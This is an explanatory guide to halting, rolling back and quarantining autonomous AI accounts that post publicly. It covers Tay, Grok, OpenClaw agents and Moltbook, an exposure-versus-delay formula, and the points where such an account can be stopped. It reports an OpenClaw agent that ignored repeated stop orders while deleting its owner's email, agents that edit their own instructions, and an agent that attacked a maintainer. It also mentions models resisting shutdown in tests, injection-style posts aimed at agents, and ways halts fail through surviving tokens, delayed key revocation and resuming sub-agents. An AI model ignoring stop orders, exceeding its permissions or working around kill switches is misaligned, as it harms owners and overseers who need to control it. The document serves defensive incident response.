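# Stopping and rolling back AI accounts that publish on their own

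## What a self-publishing AI account is, and what it means to stop one

A publishing account is an AI system with credentials that let it post publicly, on a social network, blog, code site or wiki, without a person approving each post. The operator is the person or company that runs the account and can change its settings, and the platform is the site where its posts appear. When an account misbehaves, switching off the program solves only part of the problem, because the posts stay up, other people copy them, and the cause may remain in the system's instructions or memory when somebody turns it back on.

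The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but within 24 hours a group of users exploited a weakness these measures had missed. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) lists tweets denying the Holocaust, abusing women and praising Hitler. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that by the day after launch Tay had over 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) puts its first and last messages 16 hours apart, which works out at about 100 tweets a minute. The attack doesn't explain all of the abuse, since MIT Technology Review's writer got an abusive reply to a mild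 remark about pop music. Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted the offensive tweets, but screenshots kept circulating.

Tay, an earlier account, was a chatbot. Current accounts can also research a subject, plan, and act over days with nobody talking to them. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) that had no email. They installed and configured mail software, then wrote down the setup so that it would survive a reboot. When the mail connection crashed at 3 a.m., they repaired it without being asked. After a week, such an agent typically has an email account, a browser and a social media presence, and anyone who wants to stop it has to know about all of them.

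### One post, from trigger to reader

The Bau Lab agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is designed to run on its owner's computer and act without prompting. OpenClaw is a convenient example because its documentation is unusually explicit about its parts.

A company's chatbot usually runs when a user asks it a question. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes other triggers, such as a set time, a fixed interval, or another program finishing. Explicit setup also creates a check that normally runs every 30 minutes and reports privately to the owner, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the scheduler runs outside the AI model and saves its jobs to disk, so restarting the program doesn't clear a bad job.

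The trigger calls the model, the trained network that produces the text. The operator can often swap one model for another. Some of the Bau Lab agents, for example, run on Anthropic's Claude and others on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model receives instructions along with the trigger, and in OpenClaw these are plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating rules and another for persona, tone and boundaries, and the software loads both every session. Changing a few words in the instructions can change everything the account posts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes how Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 after an instruction change. An OpenClaw agent can also edit its own instruction files, so the operator may not have written the version that led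 to a bad post.

Memory is whatever the system keeps from earlier sessions. OpenClaw keeps a daily log and an optional long-term file of facts and decisions. A false statement saved to memory on Monday can shape a post on Thursday, after the session that produced it has ended.

A model produces only text. To send that text to a website, it needs a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The website then checks the credential, the key or token that proves the account may post, but not who or what is using it. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million keys from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, and that anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. OpenClaw stores credentials apart from the instruction and memory files, so the current keys still work after an owner restores last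 week's files.

The last two parts, the platform and the audience, are outside the operator's control. The platform displays the post and can remove it or suspend the account. The audience reads the post, and on some sites it includes other AI agents, which can treat a post as an instruction. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) flagged 9,247 Moltbook posts containing phrases typical of attempts to redirect the agents reading them. These were 0.35% of the posts they collected, though the count is rough because it relies on matching text patterns.

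### Three kinds of account

The steps that lead to a post are much the same for every account, but who can interrupt them and how much the account publishes in an hour depend on who runs it.

Some companies run a single account that answers enormous numbers of people. Grok, for example, replies publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when users tag it. *Fact-check?* (2026) drew on a 10% sample of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained wordings such as "is this true", and recovered replies to 36,053 of them, about three quarters of the sample. The full sample scales up to around 8,000 requests a day for this one narrow use. The replies are also scattered across many conversations. In the sample behind *Asking Grok* (2026), users had called on Grok under 69,157 different posts. Volume can also jump suddenly. The New York Times (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account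 in one nine-day period and more than 4.4 million, or about 340 a minute, in the next, which ended on 8 January 2026. The company behind such an account can shut it off for everyone at once, but doing so also stops every harmless answer.

A private person's agent posts far less, but it may have nobody watching it. One such agent, known as MJ Rathbun, published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer. Stopping an agent like this can depend on whether its owner can reach the right machine. Krebs on Security recounts how an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, began mass-deleting her email in February 2026. Yue sent chat messages from a phone ordering it to stop, but they didn't work, and she had to run to the computer. The agent wasn't posting publicly, but there's no obvious reason a chat message would have worked better if it had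 been.

Large numbers of agents can also post at once under many different owners. The clearest example is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, though its size depends on what one counts. Its homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents in February, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 183,565 accounts had posted or commented by the end of July, producing 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers a somewhat larger collection of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

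Posting was very uneven across days and accounts. Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts on the busiest day, 9 February, against a median of 20,421 a day in March and April. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the most active tenth of authors wrote 78.1% of posts over 15 days in April and May. The median author posted 7 times and the busiest 6,384 times, or once every 3.4 minutes. Stopping a small share of accounts would therefore have removed most of the posts.

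It is less clear who would do the cutting. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. It also found that nothing prevented a person from posting by hand while posing as an agent. Owners could stop only their own agents, and only Moltbook could act on all of them.

### Halt, rollback and quarantine

People use "stop" for at least three different actions. A halt prevents further posts. A rollback returns the model, instructions, code or memory to an earlier version. A quarantine keeps the system and its records intact but cuts it off from the public.

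To see the difference, suppose a private person's agent writes a daily note about restaurants in the person's town. It posts that a café called the Blue Heron has closed after a salmonella outbreak. There was no outbreak, and the agent had misread an inspection notice about another café. It also saved the false claim to its memory.

If the owner halts the account, no second post about the Blue Heron goes out. But the first one is still up, and people are still sharing it. The false claim is also still in the agent's memory, so the agent may well repeat it as background when posting resumes.

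If the owner instead restores yesterday's memory, that removes the claim from the system, but the agent can misread the inspection notice again tomorrow if the notice is still online. Unless the owner also halts the agent, it keeps posting in the meantime. Restoring old files over new ones can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. OpenClaw recommends keeping the instruction and memory files in a private version-control repository, which preserves older versions, but this is optional and covers only what the owner has saved there.

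Quarantine protects that evidence, so the owner can read the logs and find the misread notice. But it doesn't repair any damage, and it isolates only the agent. If a stranger has copied the account's key, they can keep posting under its name until somebody cancels the key.

None of this has helped the café's owner, because the post is still up, and removing it is a separate task. For the agent's owner, the sensible order is probably to halt the agent, preserve the records, and only then change anything.

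Tay shows what can happen when a company halts a bot without isolating it from its public account. On 25 March 2016, Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only once it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious use. Five days later, Tay was posting again. Meyer reported Microsoft's explanation that it had accidentally put the bot back online during testing. The system under test must therefore still have been able to post to the public account.

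### The phases of an incident

An incident with a publishing account has six phases: onset, detection, decision, halt, clean-up and restart. Standard computer-security practice uses broader phases. The draft of the guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, finalized in April 2025 divides an incident into detection, response and recovery (NIST, 2025). *AIR* (2026) proposes a scheme specifically for AI agents, with detection, containment, recovery and "eradication", meaning steps to keep the same failure from recurring. It builds these into the agent's own operating loop and relies partly on the agent reasoning well, which is a weakness if the agent's reasoning is what has failed.

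The finer division is useful here because an account keeps posting during the first three phases, and each can take a long time for its own reasons.

Onset is the first harmful post, though its cause, such as a changed instruction or a false memory, may be older. Detection comes when somebody with a reason to act notices the problem or an automatic monitor flags it. At high volume, problems can be hard to spot even for people who are looking. The collector that Gautam and colleagues built could fetch at most about 36,000 Moltbook posts a day, so on 9 February it caught fewer than a tenth of that day's posts.

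The decision phase runs from noticing the post to ordering a stop. Someone has to judge whether the post is bad enough and whether they have the authority to act. At Tay's average rate, a ten-minute discussion would have allowed about 1,000 more tweets. The halt phase runs from the order until posting stops, which can take a while if messages are already queued or the owner has to run to another room.

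Clean-up covers deleting or correcting posts and repairing whatever produced them. Restart is when the account returns to posting publicly. Tay's accidental return is a reason to count restart as part of the incident.

### Harmful content and harmful behaviour

Tay's first run failed because of what it tweeted, and its second because of how fast it tweeted. In the second run, the bot got into a loop with itself and several other accounts, repeating the harmless sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. According to Meyer, this went on long enough to take over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

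This kind of flooding is common where many agents post. In the archive that Gautam and colleagues assembled, 14.3% of Moltbook posts had the same author and title as another post. Finding them only required comparing names and titles. Harmful content is harder to catch because it requires reading the post and often knowing facts outside it. The Blue Heron post is polite and grammatical, and was the only one the agent made that morning. A limit on posts per minute would have caught Tay's loop within seconds but let the café post through, while a filter for offensive language would have missed both.

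## How quickly an account must be stopped

How long an operator can take to stop a misbehaving account depends mainly on how often the account posts and how many people see each post. A short formula gives a rough estimate of this time. It leaves out many factors, but it shows which quantities matter most and when no response would be fast enough.

### Estimating the exposure

Suppose an account publishes r posts an hour, and a fault makes a share p of them harmful. Each post gets v views. The operator checks a share q of the posts, and a check recognises a harmful post with probability d. The response delay, D, is the number of hours between the first time a check catches a harmful post and the time posting stops.

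The operator catches any one harmful post with probability q·d. When every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance, which is why it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. So by the time of the first catch the account has published an average of 1/(q·d) harmful posts, including the one the operator caught. It publishes r·p·D more before it stops. Multiplying the total by the views per post gives the expected exposure:

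expected exposure = v × [1/(q·d) + r·p·D]

This assumes that checks are instant, that every harmful post reaches the same number of people, and that faults are independent, so missing one harmful post doesn't make the operator more likely to miss the next. It also assumes that nobody deletes posts, so they keep collecting views after the account has stopped.

In this example, an account posts once a minute (r = 60), one post in twenty is harmful (p = 0.05), and each post gets 5,000 views. The operator automatically checks every post (q = 1) and catches 80% of the harmful ones (d = 0.8). On average, 1.25 harmful posts go out by the first catch and get 6,250 views. Every hour of delay after that adds three harmful posts and 15,000 views.

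Posting speed has no effect on the 6,250. If the account posts ten times as fast and the checks keep pace, harmful posts and the first catch both come ten times sooner. The operator's delay doesn't shrink in the same way. If the operator needs ten minutes to find a laptop and log in, the account publishes an average of half a harmful post in that time at 60 posts an hour, and five at 600.

Checks can easily fall behind when people do them. A person who can read 60 posts an hour sees every post at the lower speed, but only a tenth of them when the account publishes 600 an hour. On average, the account then publishes 12.5 harmful posts by the time the reader first catches one, and those posts get 62,500 views.

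### The longest tolerable delay

Let B be the exposure the operator is willing to accept. Setting the expected exposure equal to B and solving for the delay gives:

D = (B/v − 1/(q·d)) / (r·p)

Here B/v is the number of harmful posts the operator can tolerate. Subtracting the ones published by the first catch leaves the number that can go out during the delay, and dividing that by harmful posts per hour gives the longest allowable delay in hours. With B at 20,000 views, the operator of the example account can tolerate four harmful posts. Of these, 1.25 are published by the first catch, and the other 2.75 take 55 minutes to appear.

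The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Account | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 60 posts an hour, 5,000 views each, every post checked | 55 minutes |
| Half the posts checked | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 views per post | 15 minutes |
| 600 posts an hour | 5.5 minutes |
| 6,000 posts an hour, about Tay's average | 33 seconds |
| 50,000 views per post | None |

An account that posts ten times as fast must be stopped in a tenth of the time. Audience size has a more abrupt effect. At 50,000 views per post, the operator can tolerate only 0.4 of a harmful post, but an average of 1.25 have gone out by the time the first is caught, so even an instant halt would come too late. For this account the limit is 16,000 views per post, and above that the operator has to check posts before publication.

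The operator still has a time limit after the check is moved, because the check misses one harmful post in five. On average, 0.25 harmful posts get past it before the first catch, and 0.6 an hour afterwards. At 50,000 views each, that is 12,500 views before the catch and 30,000 an hour afterwards. The operator would have 15 minutes to halt the account.

The operator has to choose B by judgment rather than calculation. Twenty thousand views might be acceptable for a wrong football score but far too many for a wrong drug dose, so an operator whose account covers both subjects may need more than one budget.

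### What more autonomy changes

Giving an account more autonomy can mean letting it post more, watching it less, leaving it alone for longer or connecting it to more sites. These changes affect the response time differently.

Posting more raises r but often lowers v. Grok replies to thousands of people a day, and *Asking Grok* found that these replies rarely reach anyone beyond the user who asked. Harm during the delay depends on the account's views per hour, r times v. An account that posts ten times as often to a tenth of the audience therefore does no more harm per hour of delay, and it does less harm before detection.

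Having fewer people watch lowers q if people do the checking, and it probably lengthens D too. Moltbook provides some indirect evidence. After a shutdown, the site reset the agents' access tokens, so owners had to log their agents back in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorted accounts by how regularly they posted, on the theory that irregular timing suggests a person is steering. Irregular accounts made up 36.9% of authors overall but 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours after the restart. The more autonomous agents stayed silent until their owners noticed. An owner who overlooks an agent's silence may well overlook a false post too, although readers can complain about a false post.

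During a long unattended run, nobody is there to respond to an alert. If the example account's owner sleeps for eight hours after the first catch, the expected exposure is about 126,000 views. To keep expected exposure within 20,000 views with the same delay, the account would have to slow down to just under seven posts an hour overnight.

When an account publishes on several channels, the time the owner has to stop it depends on whether the channels carry the same posts. Suppose the example account publishes on three sites with equal audiences. If it writes separate posts for each site, r triples and the owner has 18 minutes. If it copies every post to all three, v triples and the owner has 100 seconds. In both cases, the delay lasts until the account has stopped publishing on all three sites.

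### How fast views and reposts build up

The example account is popular, since 5,000 views is a lot for an ordinary post. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) collected about 22,000 tweets on one day in January 2023 and recorded their view counts repeatedly for about half an hour. By then the tweets had a mean of 46 views and a median of 7, and only about 0.5% had more than 1,000. The median increase between the first 20 minutes and 24 hours was 3.75 times, which still leaves most tweets far below 5,000 views.

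On average, views peaked 72 seconds after posting. In a second collection of about 5,000 tweets, Pfeffer and colleagues found that the median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour views. So if an operator halts the example account after 55 minutes, the first harmful post may already have had nearly half the views it will get.

Newer figures cover engagement (likes, shares and comments), not views. In *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, Graffius (2026) uses 2025 data to estimate how long a post takes to get half its engagement: 52 minutes on X, 86 minutes on Facebook, 2.5 hours on Reddit, 18 hours on Instagram, 23 hours on LinkedIn, 10.6 days on YouTube and about two years on blogs.

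The posts an operator worries about may keep spreading for longer than most, so averages across all posts can mislead. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) tracks 237,677 posts on X that users had flagged for fact-checking. On average, these posts took about six hours to get half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Fact-checkers tend to pick posts that are already spreading, so this figure is probably closer to that of the posts an operator worries about than to that of a typical post.

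The formula omits these half-lives because a post that is never deleted eventually collects all its views. If somebody deletes the posts promptly, the formula overstates the exposure, and the half-lives show by how much. Removing a post within an hour prevents almost all of its views on a blog, but on X much of the audience has already seen it by then.

Reposting can also spread the harmful message in posts the account didn't write. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) model this in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, the closest published work to the formula. They assume that a harmful post prompts n* further harmful posts on average, each of which prompts n* more. Counting the original, the total is 1 + n* + n*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − n*) when n* is below one. They estimated n* from tweets sent in the second half of 2022. The median was 0.75 for the hashtag #climatescam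 and 0.44 for #americafirst, so one post became 4 posts in the first discussion and about 1.8 in the second. Half the direct follow-ups came within about 7 minutes in the first and 14 minutes in the second.

If each follow-up got as many views as the original, an n* of 0.44 would cut the example's 55 minutes to 20. At 0.75, no delay would be short enough. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since people who repost a popular account often have fewer followers than it does. Multiplying would also count some people twice if the platform's view counter already includes those who saw the post through a repost. The multiplier is most useful for copies, quotations and screenshots, which halting the account can't stop.

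A false post may also get more views than the account's usual ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjusting for factors such as the author's followers and activity. True claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The sample includes only claims that somebody thought worth checking, so it leaves out dull falsehoods. Still, an operator who takes v from the account's average post may well set it too low. If a false post got 70% more views than usual, the operator in the example would have 22 minutes.

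### Late and imperfect checks

Software that reads each post as it goes out can realistically check it instantly. When detection depends on people, it can take longer than all the steps that follow. The account keeps posting during a check, so the time the check takes must be subtracted from the tolerable delay. An owner who relies on a report every half hour waits 15 minutes on average to hear of a problem, which leaves 40 of the 55 minutes.

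Waiting for the public to notice takes much longer. On X, users can write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once raters who usually disagree have found them helpful. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the first helpful note came a median of 15.3 hours after the post, and a mean of 65.7 hours. In the median time, the example account would publish about 46 harmful posts, for 230,000 views, which is more than eleven times the budget, before anyone has begun to respond. Some readers must have spotted the problem before the raters agreed, though, so an operator who reads the replies could find out sooner.

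Most views of a post usually come before a community note appears on it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, recorded the views of some 40,000 posts every five minutes. A note reduced later views by 13.5% but total views by only 5.5%, which implies that about three fifths of the views came before the note.

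Platforms seem to have the same difficulty. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, estimated that illegal content stayed up in 2024 for an average of 6 days on TikTok and up to 286 days on YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after being notified, so much of the delay must come before anyone flags the content. An operator who practises only the response may be working on the shorter part of the delay.

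The 80% catch rate is also open to some doubt. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic detectors on tweets from a single day in 2022 that native speakers had labelled. No setting of any detector caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The same was true of GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. An operator can probably raise d to 0.8 by making the check more sensitive, but this would also cause more false trips.

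The same detectors were much better at ranking. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. A person who read only posts scoring that high, and judged each correctly, would catch about half the hateful posts, compared with about 3% in a random sample of the same size. For the example account, the reviewer would read three or four posts an hour instead of 60, and the tolerable delay would be 40 minutes. This applies to hate speech, which often shows in the wording, but not to politely worded errors like the Blue Heron post.

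### Clustered faults and viral posts

Independence is the least plausible of the four assumptions. A bad instruction or a false memory tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly, and a check that misses the mistake once will probably miss it again. Many posts on Moltbook repeat earlier ones, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of comments there were exact duplicates, with one text appearing 10,637 times.

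Suppose the 80% now means that the check detects four out of five kinds of fault and always misses the fifth. In four incidents out of five, it catches the first harmful post. In the other, it catches nothing, and the account runs until somebody notices by other means, say a day later, after 72 harmful posts. Even if every halt is instant, the average is 15.2 harmful posts and 76,000 views per incident, compared with 6,250 views when misses are independent. Nearly all of these posts come from the incidents the check misses, so responding faster to its alerts would barely help. A second check that works differently, such as a button for readers to report posts, would help much more.

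Faults also cluster in time. An account whose posts are 5% harmful over a day may post only harmful material for 72 minutes and be fine the rest of the time. During those 72 minutes p is 1, and the tolerable delay is 2.75 minutes instead of 55. The operator should therefore use the value of p expected during a fault, which will usually be much higher than the long-run average.

Posting speed has the same problem. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between successive posts and comments by 100 of the most active agents on Moltbook. About 26% of the 545,833 gaps were shorter than a second, and the agents alternated between rapid bursts and idle periods. The gaps were far from the exponential distribution expected if the agents had acted at random moments, independently of what they had just done. If the example account publishes a burst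 at one post a second, the tolerable delay during the burst is 55 seconds, whatever its hourly average.

Viral posts distort the average in another way. An average of 5,000 views per post could mean that 99 posts in 100 get 500 views and the other gets 450,500. An incident with four harmful posts would then usually produce 2,000 views, a tenth of the budget. But in about 4% of such incidents, at least one post would go viral and exposure would be more than 22 times the budget. The average across incidents would still be 20,000 views, although no incident would get close to that number.

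Real audiences vary enough in size for this to matter. The top 1% of false claims that Vosoughi and colleagues traced routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, posts that received a note averaged 2.7 million views, and a post with that many views would use more than 130 times the example's budget.

Stopping an account faster makes a viral harmful post less likely, because fewer harmful posts go out, but it can't reduce how far a viral post spreads. An operator who worries mainly about a harmful post going viral should therefore limit the number of harmful posts. In the example, keeping the chance of a viral one to about 2% means allowing an average of two harmful posts per incident, which gives the operator 15 minutes to stop the account.

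## Where an account can be stopped

An operator with 15 minutes to stop an account needs to know the seven points where it can be stopped, who has access to each, and what keeps running after each is used.

| Stop point | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Anyone whose messages the agent accepts | At once if the software recognises the phrase; otherwise at the model's next step, or never | Background commands, the schedule | Little |
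| Process | Anyone who controls the program | Seconds if forced, longer if it finishes its work first | Copies elsewhere | Everything else the program does |
| Schedule | Anyone who controls the program | From the next planned run | The current run, other triggers | Harmless scheduled posts |
| Model provider's key | The key's owner, the provider | Five seconds to 23 minutes for Google's keys | Scripts that need no model, models from other providers | Every program that uses the key |
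| Posting credential | The account's owner, the platform | Depends on the platform and on any tokens still valid | The agent, its other accounts | Other tools that use the credential |
| Platform account | The account's owner, the platform | Depends on the platform | The agent, its other accounts | People's own use of the account |
| Host machine | Anyone with physical or administrator access | Seconds, once somebody reaches it | Copies on other machines | Everything else on the machine |

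### A message to the agent

Telling the agent to stop is the easiest method to try but the least reliable, because the model has to read the message, keep it in memory and follow it.

Summer Yue's trouble with her email began when her OpenClaw agent lost an instruction. In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". Her real inbox held more text than the model could take in at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation, a step called compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

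Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. According to Windows Central, it deleted hundreds of emails before she killed all the processes on the computer.

The most likely explanation is that OpenClaw passed her orders to the model as ordinary conversation. The software aborts a run when it receives certain phrases, whatever the model is doing. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases but don't mention her case (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three of her orders.

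The stop phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop" would halt the restaurant agent, but "Stop posting about the Blue Heron" would go to the model. By default, the model gets that message only at the next break between its steps, so a long command can finish before the model receives it.

Yue's agent later apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must get approval before acting. A saved rule may well outlast an instruction given in chat, but it works only if the model follows it. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but wasn't sure she had found them all, so compaction may not be the full explanation.

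Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the kill switch must be outside the agent. The trade publication TechTarget gives the same advice, arguing that an agent that can ignore a kill switch will do so. That claim is too strong as a general rule, but Yue's case still supports the advice, because losing one instruction and getting the next ones too late would have been enough to keep the agent from stopping.

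### The process and its schedule

Killing the process works whether or not the model cooperates, but somebody has to reach the machine, in person or remotely. An orderly stop is slower than a forced one. OpenClaw's agents run inside a background program called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the reply to a stop request sent through the Gateway's own chat confirms only that the stop is scheduled. The Gateway gives running work time to finish before cancelling the rest, so a half-written post may still go out. On a Mac, the Gateway starts again after a reboot unless the owner adds an option to the stop command to disable the service.

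Turning off the schedule prevents future runs but doesn't stop the current one. It may also leave other triggers active, since OpenClaw's *Automations* covers incoming web requests and Gmail messages as well as timed jobs. Some agents can also create new jobs. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, turns off the scheduling tools during scheduled runs so that jobs can't keep creating more jobs.

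Closing the program may only postpone a scheduled post. According to Anthropic's description of its agent Cowork, which Willison quotes, Cowork skips a task if the computer is asleep or the app is closed, then runs it when the computer wakes or the owner reopens the app.

### The model provider's key

Most agents use a model on another company's servers and need an access key to reach it. Without the key, the agent can't get new text from that model. Neither can any other program that shares the key, as OpenAI's *How can I delete my API key?* points out.

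Deleting a key can also take many minutes to work. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials in which a security researcher deleted a key and kept sending requests with it. Google's servers kept accepting some requests for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Newer keys for Google's Gemini models stopped working in about a minute, and service account keys, which identify programs, in about five seconds. Google initially declined to fix the delay but reopened the report in May 2026.

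For the example account, 16 minutes is tolerable. At 600 posts an hour, the limit is 5.5 minutes, so even the shortest of the ten delays could be too long.

The key covers only one provider, and OpenClaw can fall back to another model when the first fails. The MJ Rathbun agent, for example, switched between providers. A script that posts text written earlier doesn't need a model.

### The posting credential and the platform account

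Revoking an account's posting credential makes the platform refuse any post sent with it, whichever program sends it. The owner can usually revoke it from the platform's website, on any device. The platform can also revoke credentials, and Moltbook silenced all its agents at once when it reset their access tokens. The agent keeps running and its records stay intact, but other tools that share the credential stop working.

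In Yue's case, the equivalent would have been revoking the agent's access to her Gmail account, which she could probably have done from her phone.

The main difficulty is that a system may use a long-lived credential to issue short-lived tokens, which can keep working after the credential is revoked. Okta, which sells login management to companies, describes this problem in the guide to its kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable three components by hand to stop the agent from getting new tokens. Existing tokens still work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Leon cites earlier research on Amazon's cloud service in which a deleted key could still create new credentials for four seconds. After revoking a credential, the owner should therefore check for any others created just before or after.

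An agent whose browser is logged in to the platform doesn't need the key, so the owner also has to end open login sessions and change the password. For an OpenClaw agent, the configuration file is a good place to start looking for credentials. Krebs on Security quotes the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who found that the file contains every credential the agent uses.

Suspending the whole platform account blocks both the key and the browser. It also locks out any people who post from the account, and it may hide posts that the owner needs as evidence. Anyone other than the owner or the platform can only report the account and wait, possibly for hours, for a response.

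### The host machine

Switching off the machine stops everything on it, including harmless programs, and erases any records held only in working memory. If the agent's software starts automatically, it will run again when somebody turns the machine back on. Switching off the machine works best for a private person's agent on a single computer. Powerful AI systems run across many machines, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that unplugging one machine would not stop them.

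### What survives a halt

Published posts stay up however the account is stopped, unless a suspension hides them. Posts scheduled through the platform's own tools can still go out while the agent is off, because the platform stores and publishes them itself.

Sub-agents are harder to keep track of. An agent starts them to do parts of a task, and they can start sub-agents of their own. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, an agent can by default have five active sub-agents per session, and the chain can be five levels deep. In principle, that allows 3,905 sub-agents under one agent.

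How many of an agent's helpers a stop reaches depends on how it is sent. Typing "/stop" in the agent's chat cancels its active helpers and any active helpers under them. If another program sends OpenClaw an abort request without naming a particular run, the request doesn't reach the helpers. Restarting the Gateway isn't enough either, because interrupted helpers can resume afterwards unless the owner explicitly stopped them. OpenClaw's reply to "/stop" gives the number of helpers it stopped and the number it failed to stop, so the owner should read it before assuming the stop worked.

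In Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents, aborting a helper stops it immediately, but the helper restarts the next time its parent agent calls it, so the owner has to stop the parent as well.

Commands that an OpenClaw agent deliberately started in the background can keep running after the agent's run ends. OpenClaw's instructions for ending such a command from chat are to ask the agent to kill it, which again depends on the model doing so. Killing the command on the machine is more reliable.

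Stopping the agent's process on one computer does not stop a copy running on another. Revoking a credential that both copies use stops both from posting, but a second account has its own credential and keeps posting until the owner revokes that one too.

### The order of steps

Suppose the owner of the restaurant agent is on a train when a friend calls about the Blue Heron post. The owner has a phone, and the agent is on a computer at home. A safe order would be:

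1. **Revoke the posting credential**, along with any valid tokens and open login sessions. If the platform has no quick way to do this, deactivate the account. Then do the same for the agent's other accounts, starting with the one that has the largest audience.
2. **Cancel posts queued on the platform and watch the public page.** Queued posts may no longer need the credential, so they can still appear.
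3. **Disable the schedule and every other trigger, but don't delete them.** If the current run ends first, a trigger can start another one. The settings may also help explain what went wrong.
4. **Stop the agent and its helpers, then the process**, using whatever option keeps it off after a reboot.
5. **Delete the model provider's key** if somebody may have copied it, or if the agent may be running somewhere the owner can't reach. Otherwise this mostly breaks other programs.
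6. **Switch off the machine** only if the process won't stop, because doing so can destroy evidence.

Revoking the credential comes first because it blocks the agent, its helpers and any copies that use that credential in one action. An owner who starts by stopping processes has to find each one while the others keep posting. The owner on the train can also do the first two steps by phone and leave the rest until home.

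If someone already at the computer can kill the process in seconds, they should do that before revoking the agent's posting credential, or two people can do both at once. If the agent is also deleting email, revoking that credential won't stop the deletions, so killing the process is just as urgent.

After the first step, the agent may keep trying to post, saving the failed attempts for later. The owner has to clear the saved posts before issuing a new credential, or they may all go out at once.

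### Stopping one reply or a whole company's agents

A halt can cover anything from one reply to everything a company runs. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch. It claims that an operator can use the product to stop a single request, a session, one running agent or a whole tenant, meaning a customer's entire account. For a bot that answers people on a social network, these would roughly correspond to one reply, one conversation, all the bot's replies, and all the company's agents, including those unrelated to the bot.

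How much to stop depends on where the fault is. If one user has talked the bot into abusing people in a single conversation, stopping that session may be enough. The false claim about the Blue Heron is in the agent's memory, so the owner has to stop the whole agent. A stolen key that all of a company's agents share could justify stopping the entire customer account. When the cause is unknown, it is usually better to start by stopping the agent, since stopping less may leave it posting while the operator investigates.

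MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how to block an agent at model proxies, the relays that carry requests to a model. The block works only on proxies where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that the customer runs itself. The instructions cover stopping one agent at a time, after a person has reviewed the case and confirmed the decision. MuleSoft advertises a broader halt that blocks an agent at every model proxy at the same time. According to Axios, the company also claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Neither the advertisement nor the instructions include test results.

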